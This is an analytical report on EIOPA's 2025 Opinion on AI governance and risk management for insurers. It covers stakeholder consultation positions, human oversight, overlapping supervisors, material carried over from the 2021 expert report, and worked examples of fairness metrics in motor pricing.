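### Bought-in and generative systems

Many insurers buy AI systems from other companies and cannot see the training data or code. Insurance Europe argued that EIOPA's expectations for records of these should not apply to purchased systems. It said insurers should only have to take reasonable steps to get information from the provider, which it described as legally required to share documentation. The AI Act gives this argument limited support, because its duty to give deployers detailed instructions applies to high-risk systems, which the draft Opinion excluded.

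Commain called the difference between developer and deployer "totally irrelevant" to customers. In Commain's view, an insurer should remain liable for harm caused by its use of AI, whoever built the system, just as Solvency II keeps it responsible for outsourced work. BETTER FINANCE did accept that developers and deployers could have different record-keeping duties. The two federations' positions are therefore partly compatible, because an insurer can be fully answerable to its customers without holding every file itself. The 2021 table already allowed for this to some extent by making an exception for records that are too burdensome to keep.

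The draft expected firms to be able to reproduce an AI system's results, but the actuaries questioned whether this was always possible, since some systems involve chance. The AAE asked whether the requirement was an "obligation of results", which a firm must achieve, or an "obligation of means", which requires only reasonable efforts. It also raised the environmental impact of storing large datasets for long periods. Commain likewise wanted insurers to consider the energy AI uses, a subject the expert group had left out of its principles.

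In its summary, the AAE recommended an obligation of means for explanations. In its full response, it went further and suggested that EIOPA might restrict unexplainable models where the impact was high. Insurance Europe wanted more flexibility for generative AI, since a large language model's developers often cannot explain in simple terms why it produced a particular answer. It argued that a strict requirement could stop insurers from using such models.

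BETTER FINANCE distinguished three kinds of explanation: how a firm governs AI, how a model works, and how the model reached a particular decision. Commain thought insurers should aim for all three but did not expect every employee to manage the last two. Staff should at least be able to tell customers whom to ask and how to seek redress. Where an insurer could not explain a model's output, it should be able to have a person process the same data and compare the results. This would work well for a disputed claim, but less well for a system that makes thousands of small decisions a day. These comments were about EIOPA's main text, not the annex.

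### Human oversight

Insurance Europe wanted the Opinion to acknowledge that people could supervise a system as a whole ("human on the loop") without taking part in every decision ("human in the loop"). For low-risk uses, it would allow automated oversight, with people stepping in for important decisions or anomalies. The AAE strongly supported a "human-in-the-loop" principle, which it considered essential to people's right to challenge automated decisions.

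EIOPA had not chosen between the two positions. The draft covered internal controls, staff roles and training, and did not require a person to review each decision. EIOPA did not attribute this part to the 2021 report. The positions also overlap, because a customer can challenge an automated decision afterwards if someone has the authority to review it.

Respondents disagreed more sharply over the role of company boards. The draft made members of an insurer's administrative, management or supervisory body responsible for defining its AI policy and communicating it to staff. Insurance Europe considered this a job for executives, since such bodies generally have an oversight role. Commain supported EIOPA's proposal and argued that board members would take more care if they were liable.

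### Two supervisors for one insurer

Insurance Europe reported that some countries, which it did not name, had indicated they would probably not leave enforcement of the AI Act to their financial supervisors and might choose their data protection authority instead. One authority would then oversee an insurer's high-risk systems under the Act, while the insurance supervisor applied EIOPA's Opinion to the insurer's other AI systems. In a public statement on 15 May, Insurance Europe (2025) asked EIOPA to acknowledge this possibility and explain how authorities would manage any overlap.

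In such a country, an insurer could answer to one authority for its health insurance pricing model and another for its motor pricing model, even if the same team had built both. The overlap could go further than the federation described, because EIOPA noted in the draft that Solvency II and the IDD apply to all AI systems in insurance, including those the Opinion excludes. The insurance supervisor would therefore keep its powers over the health model too, and the two authorities could reach different conclusions about the same system.

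This problem did not come from the 2021 report, and EIOPA could not remove it by redrafting the Opinion, because each member state chooses the authority. EIOPA could at most encourage the authorities to cooperate. Postponing the Act's high-risk obligations to December 2027 gave them more time to work out how.

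## The final Opinion and what it took from the 2021 report

EIOPA's *Opinion on AI Governance and Risk Management* (2025), published on 6 August, keeps the structure of the draft, including its six areas of safeguards. EIOPA changed much of the wording after the consultation, and on several points the final text is closer to the 2021 report than the draft was.

### Legal form

EIOPA addressed the Opinion to national supervisors and issued it under Article 29 of its founding regulation, which gives it the task of building consistent supervision across the EU. An insurer that ignores the Opinion does not in itself breach the law, but its supervisor may rely on the Opinion when judging whether the insurer complies with Solvency II, the IDD or the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which contains the EU's rules on IT risk in finance.

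In its 2022 letter, EIOPA had proposed Guidelines, which are stronger than an Opinion. Under Article 16 of the same regulation, supervisors and firms must make every effort to comply with Guidelines. Each supervisor has two months to tell EIOPA whether it will comply and, if not, why. An Opinion has no such procedure, so a supervisor can choose not to use it without giving a reason.

In its *Impact Assessment of Opinion on AI governance and risk management* (2025), EIOPA compared issuing an Opinion with taking no action, and general guidance with detailed guidance on particular uses. It did not consider Guidelines or explain the change of instrument. EIOPA preferred general guidance because insurance law already covered AI, and because detailed guidance on every use would require extensive resources and could only be issued gradually. It accepted that general guidance might lack the detail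 some uses need, and that poorly governed systems could reach customers as a result.

Insurance Europe had questioned the claim that the draft Opinion created no new requirements. According to DLA Piper, EIOPA replied that "should" is non-binding, as in its other guidance. DLA Piper also reports that EIOPA thinks firms outside the scope of Solvency II, the IDD or DORA must still apply the Opinion's principles proportionately. This is hard to reconcile with the claim of no new requirements, since a broker exempt from DORA would otherwise have no reason to follow principles based on DORA.

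### Three pricing systems

The Opinion covers AI systems that the AI Act neither prohibits nor classifies as high-risk. Three ways of setting premiums illustrate the limits of this scope.

The Opinion does not cover AI systems that price life insurance for individuals, because they are on the Act's high-risk list and EIOPA wanted to avoid overlap with the Act. The Act's high-risk duties have been postponed until December 2027. Until then, neither the Act's detailed requirements nor the Opinion applies to these systems, although Solvency II and the IDD do.

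An AI system that prices motor insurance falls within the Opinion. Motor cover is compulsory and the system probably affects many customers. EIOPA counts both as signs of greater impact, so the insurer would likely rate the system as higher-risk. The insurer would then need to test, document and explain the system more thoroughly than a tool that sorts internal documents.

The position is less certain if the motor insurer uses a GLM. In a footnote, EIOPA quotes the European Commission's guidelines on the Act's definition of AI. These exclude systems that speed up or approximate established methods "such as linear or logistic regression", which they say do not go beyond basic data processing. Long-standing use is one sign of such a system. A conventional GLM is therefore probably not AI under the Act, but the passage is about mathematical optimisation and does not mention insurance pricing.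 The AAE had asked for a clearer boundary between AI and traditional actuarial models, and EIOPA notes that the Commission's AI Office may clarify the definition further.

Whether a generalised linear model (GLM) counts as AI makes little practical difference in motor insurance, because insurance law covers the model either way. It matters much more in life insurance, where a GLM that does not count as AI would not be subject to any of the AI Act's high-risk duties.

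### From six principles to six areas

| Principle in the 2021 report | Area in the 2025 Opinion | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| Proportionality | None | Now a rule that applies to all six areas |
| Fairness and non-discrimination | Fairness and ethics | Much less on pricing and financial inclusion |
| Data governance and record-keeping | Data governance; documentation and record keeping | Split into two areas |
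| Transparency and explainability | Transparency and explainability | Customers receive explanations of decisions on request |
| Human oversight | Human oversight | Attention to employees' jobs becomes optional |
| Robustness and performance | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | New heading and links to DORA |

The change to proportionality is mostly in presentation, since the expert group had also used it to decide how strictly to apply the other principles. The heading "Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity" is also the title of Article 15 of the AI Act. *Integrating AI Systems*, a law firm's article on Mondaq, notes that the Opinion's themes reflect the Act's principles for high-risk AI. Fairness is an exception, because it is not the heading of any of the Act's articles on the requirements for high-risk systems. EIOPA bases it on the IDD.

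The EU adopted the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) in 2022, so the expert group could not use it in its 2021 report. EIOPA relies on DORA's rules for managing IT risk, keeping services running during a failure and having fallback plans. In the final Opinion, EIOPA also added advice to check an AI system's connections to other AI systems, because these connections could affect its security.

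The experts had wanted insurers to assess how AI affects employees' work and, where relevant, to train union representatives. EIOPA kept the general advice on staff training but mentioned a dialogue with "social partners" (unions and employers) only as something firms could choose to set up.

### What EIOPA copied

Annex I still contains the indicators, table of records and fairness metrics that EIOPA says it "extracted" from the 2021 report. The descriptions of the metrics are almost identical to those in the report and repeat an error in the calibration example, which refers to patients of different "ethical backgrounds" where the experts clearly meant "ethnic". EIOPA also kept the recruitment examples, which are outside the Opinion's scope.

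The annex has little force, however, because EIOPA added a statement that the examples are "for illustrative purposes only" and not prescriptive. An insurer pricing motor policies could use the indicators to justify a higher-risk rating and the table to plan its records, or it could use its own method. In the main text, EIOPA lists criteria for the assessment but does not ask firms to combine severity and likelihood grades, as they would with the expert group's grid.

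A footnote in the final Opinion also contains copied text that EIOPA did not credit. It deals with proxy discrimination, where an insurer infers a sensitive characteristic, such as ethnicity, from an apparently legitimate one, such as location. The Commission had given guidance on this after the Test-Achats judgment of 2011, in which the EU's Court of Justice barred insurers from using sex to set individual premiums. Insurers may still price by engine size, even if men drive more powerful cars, but may not price motor cover by a driver's height or weight.

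EIOPA's summary of these examples matches a footnote in the 2021 report word for word, including the ungrammatical phrase "it is not possible to price differentiation". The draft had no such footnote, so EIOPA must have taken the passage from the report, or from another text with the same wording, while revising the draft.

Other similarities are weaker evidence that the Opinion drew on the 2021 report. Both texts say that data should be accurate, complete and appropriate, and explain these terms in nearly the same way. But the expert group took its explanations from rules made under Solvency II, which EIOPA could have consulted directly.

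### Changes from the draft

| Subject | 2021 report | Draft Opinion | Final Opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias in data | Make reasonable efforts to remove it | Data "free of bias" | Make reasonable efforts to remove it |
| Records listed in the table | For high-impact uses | "Should be kept" | "Could be kept" |
| Label on the table of records | No reference to the Act's high-risk list | "High-risk AI use cases" | "Higher risk uses of AI systems" |
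| Fairness metrics | Choose case by case; too early for use in regulation | Examples, with no warning about their limits | Examples to treat "with caution" |
| Models that nobody can fully explain | Acceptable with other safeguards if there is no practical alternative | Acceptable with other safeguards | Acceptable with other safeguards if there is no suitable alternative |

The new wording on bias is close to a sentence in the 2021 report, where the experts explained that nobody can remove bias completely, since there will always be more men or more women driving certain types of vehicle. The AAE had also proposed a test of "reasonable steps" in the consultation, so EIOPA may have drawn on the report, the actuaries' proposal, or both.

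EIOPA also dropped the draft's requirement for "representative" data. In the final Opinion, it asks for complete data and gives sufficient historical information as an example. This is a loss for customers, because an insurer can have decades of records that include very few people from a particular minority.

Some changes strengthened the text. EIOPA added the number of customers affected, including vulnerable ones, to the main criteria for assessing impact. The expert group's indicators had included both customer numbers and vulnerable customers. Despite Insurance Europe's objection, EIOPA also kept board members responsible for AI policy, and changed "should be responsible" to "are responsible".

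Under a new paragraph, insurers remain responsible for systems they buy from other companies and should obtain adequate information about the systems' training data and limitations. If the supplier's intellectual property rights prevent this, the insurer should reduce the risk in other ways, such as contract terms, external audits and its own testing. The expert group had also warned that such rights could make it hard to check outsourced data and tools.

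### Fairness metrics and actuarial fairness

EIOPA is cautious about the metrics because they can conflict with actuarial fairness, the principle that customers with the same risk pay the same price. Suppose, for example, that 100 people from each of two groups apply for motor insurance, and that 80 in group A and 50 in group B are low-risk. The insurer identifies everyone's risk correctly and charges low-risk customers €400 and high-risk customers €600.

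The prices are actuarially fair, but 80% of group A and only 50% of group B pay the low premium, so they fail demographic parity, which requires equal shares. To offer the low premium to 65% of each group, the insurer would have to charge 15 low-risk people in group A €600 and 15 high-risk people in group B €400. Its income would stay the same, but 30 people would pay a price that did not match their risk. The insurer would also have to use group membership, which EU law does not allow in pricing if the groups are defined by sex or ethnicity.

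Real insurers misclassify some people, which creates another conflict. Suppose the insurer correctly classifies 90% of low-risk people and 90% of high-risk people in each group, which satisfies equalised odds. In group A, 74 people get the low premium, and 72 of them (97%) are low-risk. In group B, 50 people get it, and 45 of them (90%) are low-risk. The low premium is a more reliable sign of low risk in group A, so the system fails calibration.

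A failed fairness test gives the insurer a reason to check whether the difference in risk is real or comes from biased data, but it does not prove unfair treatment. Although EIOPA issued the Opinion to make supervision more consistent, it leaves the choice of metric to the firm and sets no limit for an acceptable gap. Two supervisors could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same 30-point difference.

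### What EIOPA left out

The Opinion does not include the 2021 report's most specific advice on pricing. In essential types of insurance, EIOPA's expert group wanted insurers to reduce the effect of credit scores, location, income, occupation and education on vulnerable people where these factors had only a limited causal link to claims. It argued, for example, that there is little reason to think a low credit score makes a flood more likely. Some insurers already chose not to charge customers with low scores or in certain locations the full 20–40% increase that the claims risk might justify. The experts acknowledged that other policyholders then bear the cost.

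The Opinion does not mention credit scores. EIOPA expects firms to make reasonable efforts to remove unlawful proxies for protected characteristics, which is a narrower test. A credit score might pass it and still make insurance more expensive for poor people, because poverty is not in itself a protected characteristic under EU equality law.

Financial inclusion also has a smaller role in the Opinion than in the 2021 report. In 2021 the experts treated it as part of an insurer's social responsibility and asked firms to avoid reinforcing existing inequalities. They cited the Dutch insurers' association, which monitors how more detailed risk assessment affects premiums. In the Opinion, EIOPA mentions financial inclusion only as a criterion for assessing an AI system's impact. A motor insurer should take more care with its pricing model because people need motor cover, but EIOPA does not ask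 it to make that cover more affordable.

The Opinion also omits the advice against exploiting customers' "willingness to pay". For pricing, EIOPA refers supervisors to its 2023 Supervisory Statement on Differential Pricing Practices, which describes practices that it considers incompatible with treating customers fairly. The statement mainly targets "price walking", where an insurer repeatedly raises renewal premiums for customers who seem unlikely to shop around, a practice the expert group had also discussed. In its August 2025 legislative impact assessment, EIOPA still named the wider exploitation of willingness to pay as a significant concern for consumer protection.

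A plausible explanation for all these omissions is that the expert group believed ethical use of AI required more than obeying the law, whereas EIOPA was interpreting existing law and had promised to add no requirements. EIOPA could therefore include voluntary social commitments only as suggestions. That limit does not fully explain why it left out credit scores, which it could have discussed as an example of its fairness rule.

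### Reception and use since August 2025

In its *AAE Note on EIOPA's Opinion on AI Governance and Risk Management* (23 October 2025), the Actuarial Association of Europe supports the proportionate approach and expects it to reduce uncertainty and bring supervisors' practices closer together. The association also welcomes Annex I and the recognition that fairness metrics can conflict with actuarial fairness. It had asked for caution on the metrics during the consultation.

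National supervisors decide how much the Opinion matters in practice. In October 2025, DLA Piper was still waiting for further guidance from them, EIOPA and the Commission. The firm advised insurers to prepare in the meantime and noted that those in Italy also had to follow national AI legislation.

The International Association of Insurance Supervisors (IAIS), which sets standards for insurance supervision worldwide, published a paper on supervising AI in July 2025. EIOPA describes the Opinion as aligned with the IAIS's work and links to the paper in the same footnote where it credits the 2021 report. The shared footnote is not evidence that the IAIS used the expert group's work.

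The Opinion applies to a growing number of systems. EIOPA's 2024 report on digitalisation found that 50% of responding insurers used AI in non-life insurance, and another 30% expected to start within three years. In life insurance, 24% used it and another 39% expected to start in that period. Insurers developed most of their AI systems in-house and said they mainly used simpler, more explainable algorithms.

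EIOPA's *Generative AI Market Survey* (2026) found that nearly two-thirds of the 347 insurers surveyed across 25 countries were already using generative AI, although most were still at the proof-of-concept stage. They used it mainly for internal tasks such as extracting data and processing documents, according to XBRL International's *Insurers moving fast on GenAI with guardrails in place* (2026). Most bought finished products or built on other companies' models, according to GRC Report's *EIOPA Survey Highlights Rapid but Measured Generative AI Adoption*. The 2021 table of records is harder to apply to these systems, because an insurer cannot keep training data that its supplier will not share. The Opinion's new paragraph on suppliers is more useful for such systems.

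GRC Report adds that nearly half of the insurers had a dedicated AI policy, almost double the share in 2023. The Opinion may have contributed to the increase, but so may the AI Act and the spread of generative AI.

From August 2027, two years after the Opinion's publication, EIOPA plans to examine whether supervisors' practices are becoming more consistent. Greater consistency would not by itself show that customers are treated more fairly. EIOPA also expects to analyse particular AI systems in more detail and issue further guidance where appropriate.
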